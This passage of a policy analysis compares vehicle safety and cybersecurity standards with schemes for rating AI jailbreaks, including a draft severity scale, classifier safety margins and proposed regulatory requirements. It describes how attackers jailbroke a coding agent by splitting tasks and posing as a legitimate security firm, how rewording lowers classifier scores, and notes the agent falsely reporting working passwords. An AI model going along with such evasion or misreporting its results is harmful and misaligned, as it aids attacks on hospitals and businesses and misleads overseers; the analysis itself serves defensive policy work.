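| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In Case A, the attack had medium feasibility for the first attacker and high feasibility for the copier, so a severe safety impact gives risk values of 4 and 5 respectively. If the camera only informs the driver and the likely result is a light injury, the values fall to 2 and 3. Case B always falls in the right-hand column. The table also has no row for Case B's victims, such as a hospital whose computers stop working, because they are not road users.

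### One sign, a fleet and a model

If 10,000 cars pass an altered sign each day, 2% of them have the vulnerable camera, and the camera misreads the sign on 40% of passes, there will be 80 misreadings a day until someone cleans the sign. Most will do no harm, because drivers ignore the display or traffic holds them back. But some cars adjust their speed automatically to match the reading. In 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee put a strip of tape on a 35 mph sign, and an older Tesla read it as 85 and accelerated until the driver braked.

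Every car with the same software has the same weakness, so a pattern that works in one town will probably work in others. Altering 500 such signs would cause 40,000 misreadings a day. EVITA, the earlier vehicle-security project, allowed for this by putting a possible death in one vehicle in class 3 and possible deaths in several vehicles in class 4. The example safety ratings in ISO/SAE 21434 grade the injury without counting vehicles, so a flaw in one car and a flaw in half a million can receive the same impact rating. Still, someone has to visit each sign, and each crash hurts only a few people.

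A jailbreak has a far wider range of outcomes. Often it does no harm, because the user was only curious or the code doesn't run. At the other extreme, the model may help someone shut down a hospital. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists among the risks an increase in the scale and speed of attacks and new threats from autonomous agents. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* describes an open letter of August 2026, in which more than 100 signatories warned that attackers using AI might soon threaten businesses of many kinds, and hospitals too.

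Averages are a poor guide when harm varies this much. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 jailbroken conversations, 9,990 do no damage, nine cost somebody £10,000 each and one costs £100 million. The average loss is about £10,000 per conversation, and nearly all of it comes from a single case. Someone who investigated 1,000 of the conversations at random would have a 90% chance of missing that case and concluding that jailbreaks hardly matter.

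A scale for Case B therefore needs more classes for the most severe harms. ISO 26262 puts one death and a hundred deaths in the same class, which is tolerable for cars because few crashes kill many people. An AI developer using that scale could not distinguish a jailbreak that helps attack one clinic from one that helps attack every clinic using the same software.

### Recorded attacks

There seems to be no public record of a crash that investigators traced to an altered sign or any other attack designed to deceive a vehicle's perception. The best-known demonstrations come from researchers. The nearest thing to a real campaign was in San Francisco in July 2023, when activists immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The tactic required no knowledge of neural networks, and the harm was operational.

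The absence of recorded crashes is some evidence that such attacks are rare. Rarity is also plausible because anyone who wants to hurt drivers has simpler methods, like dropping a stone from a bridge. But investigators could easily miss an attack, because a driver who was speeding will normally get the blame and the car may not have kept the image.

There are more documented cases of people misusing AI models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and told the model they worked for a legitimate security firm, which matches Case B almost exactly. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks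 and cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks.

These cases show that serious attackers jailbreak models, but not how much the models helped them. Anthropic estimated that its model did 80 to 90% of the work in the 2025 campaign, but also reported that the model sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. A skilled group might have broken into the same organisations without it. Developers have the logs and victims know their losses, but outsiders can rarely connect the two. The record therefore includes few attacks on cars and few measurements of the harm done by attacks on models.

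### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft

In June 2026 a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led to a public dispute about how serious it was ("Keeping the requirement in force after release" covers the events). The think tank CNAS (2026) described its exact severity as contested, and there was no agreed scale for rating it. In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

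The scale has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | No further | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
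| Breadth | On how many offensive tasks does it work? | One vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

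If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is at level 0. Otherwise the assessors add up the four scores and use the total to set a provisional level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples for both ends of the scale, which are a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (level 4) and an SQL injection, a standard attack on databases, of the kind found in common tutorials (level 0).

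The first two axes correspond roughly to impact in the vehicle standard and the last two to feasibility. Adding the scores lets a high score on one axis offset a low score on another. Suppose that every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A weak but widely known jailbreak might score 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10, while a powerful one that a researcher has reported in confidence might score 4 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 9. The vehicle matrix has the same property, since moderate harm with high feasibility and severe harm with low feasibility both get a 3. This describes today's risk reasonably well, but if the powerful jailbreak leaks, its total jumps to 13. A developer would do better to plan for the score after publication, for the same reason that Breier and Hou rate attacks on cars by how feasible they are for someone copying them.

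Assessors may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it because one output is dangerous enough by itself, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another known one.

### Working the Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, logging software that an enormous number of programs used. An attacker who got a server to record a specially written line of text could run code on that server. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find this flaw at different times.

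In the December 2021 version, no other tool or model can find Log4Shell, so the jailbreak's capability gain is high and scoring continues. Breadth is still scored zero if the technique works on only one vulnerability, so the total might look modest for one of the worst software flaws on record. The power to raise the level covers this case, since Anthropic's first example of a reason to use it is a critical, hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique that found it is narrow.

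In the present-day version, the same model produces the same output, but every scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated level 0 however easy or well known it is.

That makes sense for someone deciding what to repair first, but an attacker who uses a jailbroken model to find the flaw in an unpatched server can do its owner as much damage now as in 2021. A capable agent could also help an attacker more than a scanner that only detects the flaw. It might find thousands of neglected servers and attack them one after another, which is the kind of increase in scale that Google DeepMind's framework describes. Assessors should therefore compare the jailbreak with existing tools across the whole attack, not just the discovery of the flaw.

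### Who grades, and what the scores omit

The rule against lowering a level offers less protection than it seems to, because someone still has to choose the four scores. A developer that wants a low rating can argue that capability gain is zero, without overriding the total. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS draft but point out that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models and have an incentive to understate them, since a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. They want developers to publish their grading criteria and to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a developer overrode the expert, its leadership would have to approve the override, which would be counted in published statistics.

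Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. For years American federal agencies used CVSS scores to decide how quickly to repair flaws, although the scores measure severity in the abstract, not whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The government has since replaced that approach with one that takes more account of circumstances. Resilient Cyber expects jailbreak scores to have the same problem. It also argues that a model with access to a company's live systems poses a different risk from a customer-service chatbot, even if the same jailbreak works on both.

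The objection about missing evidence of exploitation applies directly to Case B, where a developer can search its logs for signs of people using a jailbreak. The objection about access matters more for prompt injection, where the attacker exploits the permissions of the victim's agent. In Case B, the user supplies the tools and chooses the target, so the developer can't know the circumstances in advance and has to assume bad ones.

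Resilient Cyber would also prefer an outside body to own the scale. It suggests OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security that is developing its own scoring system. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in who owns the scale. The concern about ownership is still fair, and the next proposal did not remove it.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a scale that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy. Those criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes, so developers may be converging on one scale. A single scale would spare governments from translating between several, but AI companies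 would have written it for their own products.

### Harm that another tool could have caused

Capability gain is a counterfactual measure, because it compares what happens with the jailbreak to what would have happened without it. Let L be the loss from a successful attack, p₁ the attacker's chance of success with the jailbroken model, and p₀ the chance with the best alternative. Then

full expected harm = p₁ × L,

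added harm = (p₁ − p₀) × L.

If the loss is £10 million and the jailbreak raises the chance of success from 25% to 30%, the full expected harm is £3 million and the added harm is £500,000.

Vehicle engineers rate the full harm a hazard can do, so they don't lower a fatal hazard from S3 to S0 because a rival's camera would have misread the same sign. When Takata's airbag inflators were found to be at risk of exploding, 19 car makers had to recall vehicles in the United States, and none could excuse its own cars because others had the same part. Regulators do compare automated cars with, for instance, a careful human driver when they decide how safe the cars must be, but this comparison doesn't reduce the harm counted for a crash.

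There is good reason to treat models differently from vehicles, because the ability to find software flaws also helps the people who repair them, while a misread sign helps nobody. A developer that counted every attack its model might contribute to would have to block work that defenders need, even though attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic therefore tries to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and permits much of the rest. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) adds that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice, so a fixed list of dangerous abilities would soon be out of date.

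Ratings of added harm can mislead when several developers use one another's models as the baseline. Suppose the same jailbreak works on two hosted models, either of which gives the attacker a 30% chance of success, and that without them the chance is 5%. Each developer compares its model with the other's and correctly calculates an added harm of zero, so the two ratings together justify leaving the jailbreak in place. Yet if both developers repaired it, the expected loss would fall by £2.5 million. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a rival scale from a bug-bounty programme for AI, avoids this problem by making severity rise with the number of models and vendors that a jailbreak affects. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that also works on other models could get a lower rating for that reason.

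A moving baseline can also hide a gradual growth in risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this "risk creep". If each of ten successive models makes attackers 10% more effective than the last one did, every release looks like a small step, but by the end attackers are about 2.6 times as effective as at the start. The Forum objects that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, but it regards the choice between the two baselines as an open question.

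A developer can use both figures, because they serve different purposes. The added harm is what a repair would prevent if nobody else acted, which is useful when engineers have ten jailbreaks to fix and time for three. The full harm is what victims stand to lose, and a regulator needs it to notice a weakness that many models share. The full figure would be useless for setting priorities, since even a tutorial example could play some part in a disaster, but it keeps the disaster on record. The baseline for the added harm should leave out anything that attackers can get only by jailbreaking another hosted model, because otherwise developers could use each other's failures to excuse their own.

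The fourth line of the draft requirement is:

> *The developer shall give each confirmed jailbreak two ratings. The first shall count in full the worst harm to people outside the company that the model's help could credibly cause, including harm from repeated use. The second shall estimate how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers could otherwise do. It shall name the alternatives and the date of the comparison, and shall not count help that attackers can obtain only by jailbreaking another hosted model. The developer may use the second rating to decide which repairs come first, but not to reduce the first rating. An assessor independent of the developer may raise either.*

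## Limiting the claim to stated conditions of use

Even after describing its attackers and rating the harm they could do, a developer cannot promise that a system will withstand every attack in every situation, so it has to state the conditions under which its promise applies. Makers of automated vehicles do this with an operational design domain (ODD), which lists the conditions a driving function is designed for, such as road type, speed and weather. An ODD works because a car can usually detect when it is leaving those conditions and respond safely. A general-purpose model usually cannot detect this, so Case B needs substitutes, though each is less restrictive than an ODD.

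### How manufacturers write an ODD

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". These conditions may limit use to certain weather, places and times of day, or require certain kinds of road or traffic to be present or absent. A driverless shuttle's ODD might be one mapped route through a business park, in daylight, without snow, at up to 30 km/h.

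An ODD belongs to a driving function, so one car can have several. A car might drive itself on any motorway in a country but park itself only in garages that the manufacturer has mapped. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to make this point clearer in the UN guidance by replacing "the ADS" (automated driving system) with "an ADS feature".

The attributes in an ODD and their values also depend on one another, so WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (April 2026) proposed that the UN guidance refer to both. For example, a function may work at 130 km/h on a dry road but only at 80 km/h in heavy rain. A list that gave the maximum speed and the maximum rainfall separately would either permit 130 km/h in heavy rain or forbid it on a dry road.

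### What a vehicle does at the edge of its ODD

A car can check some conditions of use against a map and its own position, which give the country, the type of road and the distance to the next exit. It measures others with rain, light and temperature sensors. It can also monitor its own performance, for instance by detecting when its cameras can no longer find the lane markings. The map shows the end of a motorway well in advance, but a bank of fog may give almost no warning. At 130 km/h a car covers 36 metres a second, so a system that allows a person ten seconds to take over has to detect about 360 metres ahead that its conditions of use will no longer be met.

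The EU regulation calls the planned response a control strategy. The car may lower its maximum speed, ask a remote operator for help, or carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which stops it in a safe condition. The manufacturer must explain to the approval authority how the design keeps the car safe in conditions outside the ODD.

The UN rules distinguish functions that rely on a person who is ready to take over, called a fallback user, from functions that do not. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a function with a fallback user must check that this person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state, called the "mitigated risk condition". In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE objected that the draft guidance seemed to set a lower standard for functions without a fallback user. In SAE's view, both kinds must aim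 to stop in a safe place, in line with traffic rules, after leaving the ODD. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's new national standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, also specifies how a car must stop when the fallback user fails to take over. The car must be able to change lanes while stopping.

In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed open questions about these safe states, including when a function should switch itself off and what a car without a fallback user should record after it has left its ODD (paper available on GlobalAutoRegs). But everyone discussing these questions assumes that the car detects when it has left its ODD.

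### What the 2026 UN rules require

In June 2026, the UN forum adopted rules for automated driving in two texts with the same technical requirements. One is a global technical regulation, which any country, including the United States, can write into its own law. The other is UN Regulation 185, for countries that use type approval. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

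Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the January draft, lists what manufacturers must include in an ODD: geographical limits, the type and condition of roads and their speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users and traffic. According to AUTOCRYPT's description of the adopted rules, the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver inside the ODD. The draft contained general duties, such as not causing a collision, but no numerical performance requirements. With so few numbers, what the approval means depends largely on how the manufacturer describes the ODD. ("Choosing between auditing the developer and testing the product" covers how authorities approve such systems.)

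Regulation 185 also requires evidence that testing covered the ODD. According to the passages quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, manufacturers must choose test scenarios that give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and must state the method, metrics and targets they used to decide what was reasonable. Some scenarios must require the vehicle to start its fallback response. Foretellix sells software that measures coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading, but the duty is in the text it quotes. Manufacturers and assessors could still disagree considerably about what counts as "reasonable".

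### A sample ODD for the sign-reading camera

Regulation 185 doesn't apply to Case A, because the camera only assists a driver. A text on driver assistance published on EUR-Lex explains the difference: only an automated driving system can, by definition, manage every situation reasonably expected within its ODD without the driver. A manufacturer could still write an ODD for the camera. This one is invented:

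| Attribute | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Country | Germany |
| Roads | Public roads with fixed metal speed-limit signs |
| Speed | Up to 130 km/h, or up to 80 km/h in rain |
| Weather | Dry, or rain up to 5 mm an hour; no snow; visibility of at least 150 metres |
| Light | Daylight, or darkness with headlights on |
| Sign | Upright, facing the road, with at least 90% of its face visible |
| Outside these values | Display no limit and tell the driver that sign reading is unavailable |

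Even the first row takes some work to justify. McDermid and colleagues ask what would change if a car moved from German to French roads. Engineers would have to check whether the signs differ, and whether signs that look the same also have the same meaning and size, since size affects how far away a camera can detect them.

Engineers can sample rainy conditions. If they drive past 10,000 signs in rain typical for the country and the camera misreads ten, they can expect it to misread roughly one in 1,000 in similar rain next year. The estimate holds because the weather does not depend on the camera's weaknesses.

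An attacker can stay inside every row of the table. Suppose someone covers a tenth of the sign with a sticker divided into a grid of ten by ten squares, each black or white. The sign still meets the 90% condition, and there are

2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰

possible stickers. A computer that tried a billion of them each second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Most would do nothing, so a random sample would make the camera look excellent. The attacker needs only one that works, and can find it by calculation, as the researchers who attacked real cars did. The attacker can also choose the sign, the road and the time of day at which the camera is weakest. No coverage target for rain, light and speed measures any of this.

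Adding a row that excludes altered signs would protect the manufacturer's claim but not the driver. To act on that row, the car would have to recognise an altered sign, and a car that could do so reliably would not have been deceived by it. The rain limit is useful because crossing it switches the function off. If the car cannot detect that an exclusion applies, the function stays on and the display shows the wrong speed limit.

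A condition that the car can check works better. The ODD could include a row for the comparison with the map, which might require the limit read from the sign to be within 20 km/h of the limit on the map. A sign altered from 30 to 100 km/h would fail the check, and the car would display no limit. As long as the map is right, the check limits how wrong the displayed speed can be, although it doesn't detect the attack and a smaller alteration would pass.

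### Why a general-purpose model has no ODD

The developer of a general-purpose model could try to write the same kind of table. The permitted input would be text in many languages, up to some maximum length, perhaps with images. Every jailbreak fits that description. The developer could exclude known jailbreaks, but not undiscovered ones.

The developer also does not choose the uses. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that works in either a care home or a factory. In the care home it has to limit its force, because frail people may move unpredictably. In the factory the people at risk are mainly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to disable the robot before they start work. An engineer who doesn't know where the robot will be used can't tell which protection matters. "Downstream" safety engineering therefore starts from the context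 of use, which "upstream" work on general models mostly lacks.

When vehicle engineers don't yet know how a part will be used, ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard, lets them analyse it as a "safety element out of context", on stated assumptions about the car it will go into. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult in practice. Their example is a flat electric motor that a car maker might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle alone, or to the rear axle and both front wheels. The analysts had to consider every arrangement, which was harder than analysing one real car. Nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose model the way the analysts could list the motor's few plausible arrangements.

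It is hard to judge a failure rate without knowing how the system will be used. McDermid and colleagues observe that conventional safety targets may allow one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, or fewer, while evaluations of general models have found jailbreaks succeeding tens of percent of the time. They point out that the importance of this gap depends on the use. A 20% jailbreak success rate would hardly matter in a product that can only recommend films.

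The most serious difficulty is that a model often cannot detect when it has moved from a permitted use to a forbidden one, because a legitimate request and an attacker's may be identical. Anthropic says the difference is context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A rain sensor measures the condition that matters to the car, but a request contains only what the user chooses to reveal about authorisation, which an attacker will lie about.

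A model has an easier fallback than a car. A car that leaves its ODD on a motorway has to find somewhere to stop, whereas a chatbot can refuse to answer. An agent is more like the car, because stopping halfway through moving a customer's records may leave them in a worse state than before. But in Case B a refusal is nearly always safe, and the hard part is determining when to refuse.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, proposed applying the ODD to AI. She argued that developers should define the conditions in which a system will behave properly and then assess its hazards against that definition, because a general model otherwise has too many possible applications for anyone to evaluate its risks. Her account of the problem is convincing, but her solution suits products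 built for a particular purpose. A developer that followed it strictly could not assess a general assistant until someone had narrowed its use. Regulators may decide that such assistants should not be on sale, but as long as they are, a robustness requirement has to work with weaker limits on the conditions of use.

### Terms of use and access tiers

Terms of use are the easiest substitute. A developer can forbid cyberattacks in a contract, just as a carmaker can warn against using a function in snow in the handbook. The contract gives the developer grounds for closing an account and may help in court, but it does not change how the model responds. The EU rules for automated vehicles do not let a manufacturer rely on the handbook alone, because their definition of operational safety includes reasonably foreseeable misuse by occupants and other road users. Jailbreaks are also foreseeable,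 and a claim of robustness limited to customers who obey the developer's terms does not cover Case B.

Access tiers limit who can use an ability, which provides some of the context missing from a request. A developer that has checked that a customer runs a security business has better evidence of authorisation than the model could get from a conversation. Anthropic expects to block the riskier kinds of security work on Claude Fable 5 until it has better controls to limit access to "known good actors".

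Vetting has limits too. If a developer approves 2,000 organisations and each gives access to 50 employees, 100,000 people can use the restricted ability, and the developer has probably checked few of them individually. An attacker can steal an employee's password or apply through a front company. Even a genuine security tester may work on a system she has no permission to test. An access tier can therefore support claims about how many people have access and what the developer knows about them, but not that none of them will misuse the ability. The tier also stops restricting access once anyone can download the model's weights.

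### Narrow products and guarded components

A general model comes closest to having an ODD when it is built into a narrow product. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that engineers can predict the hazards of a system with a specific function from that function and its environment, but for a general-purpose system they would have to consider every function and every environment. A narrow product can also remove hazards. A medical advice system does not need to query its underlying model about how to make chemical weapons or hack software, and Bloomfield and Rushby say it should be unable to.

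How the builder restricts a product to its stated use matters a great deal. If the builder instructs the model to discuss only medicine, a jailbreak may overcome that instruction as it would any other refusal. A product that accepts only a few fixed kinds of question, and passes on only answers in a fixed form, gives an attacker much less room to manipulate the model. A narrow purpose doesn't keep malicious users away, though. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that users took less than a day to train Tay, a Microsoft chatbot meant for playful conversation, to post racist messages. They think Microsoft should have foreseen this by considering how malicious people behave in similar settings.

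Limiting one product to narrow conditions of use does not limit other products built on the same model. McDermid and colleagues note that people also use general models directly, and the attacker in Case B has no reason to struggle with a medical assistant when the same model is available as a general one. A developer could truthfully report that 50 products built on its model resist jailbreaks even if a 51st is easy to jailbreak.

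Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a way to set limits for individual components. They do not trust AI components to be reliable, so they surround them with simpler guards that engineers can verify by conventional means. A single guard for all conditions tends to intervene too often or too crudely, so they suggest several, each with its own small ODD, or "micro-ODD". For example, a forward-looking radar could trigger emergency braking in traffic, while longer-range cameras with non-AI software could reduce the speed on a motorway. A detector identifies the car's current micro-ODD and selects the guard. The detector has to be trustworthy, but Bloomfield and Rushby think its task is simple enough that it might not need AI.

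The idea could carry over to agents that act through tools. Suppose an agent can scan computers for weaknesses. A conventional program between the agent and the network could let the agent contact only addresses that the customer has proved they control. The program wouldn't need to process the conversation or assess anyone's motives, so a jailbreak that works on the model would have no effect on it. The limit would be enforced, and the system could detect when the agent tried to go beyond it.

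However, this approach works only for actions that pass through the guard. If the user in Case B asks for attack code and runs it on another computer, the attack never passes through the developer's guard. A guard on the text would have to determine whether a conversation amounts to help with a cyberattack. That is much harder than telling a motorway from a town street, and would almost certainly need AI.

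### Claims confined to named harms

The remaining substitute limits the claim by the kind of harm. The model stays general, but the developer might claim that its safeguards withstand certain attackers who want help with cyberattacks, without claiming anything about attackers who want insulting poems. Safeguards are stronger in some domains than in others ("Designing an adversarial test and its pass mark" covers the measurements), so a single claim about "harmful requests" would average strong protection with weak.

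A named domain needs a detailed definition. Anthropic's account of the classifiers on Fable 5, for example, sorts cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies, malware, theft of data | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, gaining higher privileges on a system | Block for now |
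| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, studying how existing malware works | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Defenders also do some of the activities in the first category, such as testing whether malware can evade their detection software. Anthropic prohibits these activities because they help attackers far more than defenders and often appear in real attacks. Work in the second category may be entirely proper, since security testers have to imitate attackers, but the classifiers block it because they cannot identify who is asking.

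These categories describe intended behaviour, not robustness, but they do establish what would count as a failure. The safeguards have failed if someone uses a jailbreak to obtain ransomware, but not if a user gets help with a patch. Anthropic also says that the classifiers may change in response to feedback and experience, so a claim based on them needs a date and a version.

The boundary between the second and third categories is blurred, so Anthropic uses a "safety margin". The classifiers allow only requests that look very clearly safe, which means they block some that are probably harmless but too closely resemble harmful ones. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false alarms to be more confident that the classifiers would catch harmful requests. It has no real equivalent of a rain sensor, so it sets a stricter limit to allow for not knowing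 exactly where the boundary is.

### The cost of a wider margin

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off. A developer receives 100,000 cyber-related requests in a day, of which 1,000 are harmful and 99,000 are harmless. A classifier scores each request's risk from 0 to 100 and blocks any request whose score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold widens the safety margin.

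| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (narrow margin) | 200 | 990 | 55% |
| 50 (medium margin) | 50 | 4,950 | 84% |
| 20 (wide margin) | 10 | 19,800 | 95% |

Moving from the narrow margin to the medium one stops another 150 harmful requests and blocks another 3,960 harmless ones, or about 26 harmless requests for each harmful one. Moving from medium to wide stops only 40 more and blocks 14,850, or about 371 for each. In general, a wider margin is worth having if

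harm from one missed request ÷ harm from one wrongly blocked request > extra harmless requests blocked ÷ extra harmful requests caught.

The developer should choose the medium margin if it thinks missing a harmful request is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, and the wide margin if it thinks it is 1,000 times as bad. Both figures are hard to defend, because the harm from misuse varies so much and because some users are blocked more often than others. Defensive work resembles attacks more than ordinary programming does, so security staff will get a large share of the false alarms, and their employers' systems may stay vulnerable for longer.

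The table applies only if people word their requests naturally. Someone who jailbreaks the model rewords the request until its score falls. If a plain request for ransomware scores 90, the attacker has to lower the score by just over 10 points to pass the narrow margin and by just over 70 to pass the wide one. A wider margin therefore makes the attack harder, but the table cannot show by how much. An attacker who has found wording that scores 15 gets through at every threshold, however few harmful requests the classifier misses in ordinary use. As with the altered sign, narrower conditions leave the attacker fewer options to try but do not guarantee that all the remaining ones are safe.

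### Excluding the hard cases

A developer allowed to limit its claim could leave out whatever it does badly. For example, it could truthfully claim robustness for single requests in English even if it found that jailbreaks work best in long conversations in other languages. This is a strong objection to allowing limited claims, and the vehicle rules only partly address it.

If a car maker excludes snow from a function's operational design domain (ODD), the function has to switch off in snow, which makes it less attractive to customers in cold countries. According to Foretellix, Regulation 185 also accepts a safety case as robust only if the tests reasonably cover foreseeable conditions in the intended area of operation, including those at and beyond the ODD's boundaries. So a manufacturer that excludes heavy rain must still show what the car does when heavy rain begins.

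An AI developer can exclude long conversations from its claim while the model continues to have them. An operational design domain is meant to prevent this kind of operation outside the stated conditions. So an exclusion should count only if the system detects the excluded condition and then refuses or restricts what it does. A developer that cannot vouch for its safeguards in a particular language would have to block high-risk cyber requests in that language or include the language in the claim. An exclusion for "adversarial inputs" would fail the same test, because a system that could detect all of them would not need the exclusion.

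The developer could still name whichever harms are convenient. Anthropic's cyber classifiers do not cover fraud and scams, including social engineering (tricking people into giving access) where no malware or other cyber element is involved. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of what these leave out, and the division may make good engineering sense. But an attack on a hospital can easily begin with a deceptive message to a receptionist, and the harm to the hospital is the same whichever classifier was responsible for stopping it. The regulator should therefore set the minimum list of harms and define each by what happens to the victim, while leaving developers free to divide the work among classifiers.

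Attackers can also split a prohibited task into steps that are each permitted, as the group that misused Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 did. A definition that classifies requests one at a time will miss such an attack, so both the claim and the tests have to cover combinations of permitted requests.

Applying all this to every conceivable harm would be unreasonable. Most of what a general model does lies outside any robustness claim, and the model shouldn't have to refuse harmless requests, such as those for recipes, because the developer hasn't tested them against attackers. For harms that are not on the regulator's list, the developer need only publish what the claim leaves out, so that customers don't assume they are protected. The developer should also publish how many legitimate requests its safeguards block, because it could otherwise meet any claim about cyberattacks by making the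 model refuse all questions about computers.

The fifth line of the draft requirement is:

> *The developer shall state the harms, products, access tiers and model version that its robustness claim covers, and the date of the claim. The claim shall cover help with cyberattacks, including help that a user assembles from requests which the safeguards permit one at a time. Within a harm that the claim must cover, the developer may exclude a condition of use only if the system detects that condition and then refuses or restricts the request, and shall test on both sides of the boundary. The developer shall publish all exclusions and the share of legitimate requests that its safeguards block.*

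## Choosing between auditing the developer and testing the product

A developer's robustness claim still needs checking, even if it names the attackers and conditions it covers. An authority can audit how the developer works or test the product, which here means trying to make it fail. Vehicle cyber security rules rely mainly on audits. They include some testing, but they allow an authority to approve a vehicle without anyone testing its camera on an altered sign.

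A rule can require a process, a test or a result. For Case B, a process rule might require the developer to keep a procedure for finding jailbreaks. A test rule might require somebody to spend 200 hours looking for them, and a result rule might forbid release if that person finds a universal jailbreak. Under a rule that requires a test but no result, the developer must look for jailbreaks but can release the model regardless of what it finds.

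### Approval under Regulation 155

A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system (CSMS), the organisational processes by which it handles cyber risk. It sends documents describing these processes to the approval authority and signs a declaration that it has the processes and will maintain them. The authority checks that the processes cover development, production and the years after production ends. They must include ways of identifying risks, testing vehicles and keeping the risk assessment current. The certificate is valid for at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it sooner.

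The manufacturer then applies for approval of a particular vehicle type. The text published by UNECE requires an "exhaustive" risk assessment of that type and proportionate protection against the risks it identifies. The manufacturer must also do "appropriate and sufficient testing" to verify that its protective measures work.

Next, the authority or its technical service (a body that carries out approval tests) examines documents under paragraph 5.1.1, including the risk assessment, the manufacturer's test results and the design information behind them. Under paragraph 5.1.2, it tests a vehicle to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the documented measures. It tests a sample, concentrating on risks rated high in the risk assessment.

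Paragraph 5.1.3 requires the authority to refuse approval on grounds that include an incomplete risk assessment, missing protection against an identified risk, and insufficient testing by the manufacturer. Paragraph 5.1.4 also requires refusal if the authority has not received enough information to judge.

VCA's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* calls this regulation "audit based" and very different from conventional ones. Assessors from VCA, the British approval authority, examine the manufacturer's management system and interview people who work there. An authority assessing a brake, by contrast, can measure the stopping distance.

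### How a claim passes without an attack

Suppose the manufacturer in Case A says its car is protected against altered signs because the car compares the camera's reading with a map. The CSMS audit finds a sound process for identifying risks. The risk assessment rates the risk from altered signs as medium. The manufacturer tests the comparison by feeding the software a camera reading of 100 and a map limit of 30, and the software correctly displays nothing. The documents agree with one another, so they pass the check under 5.1.1.

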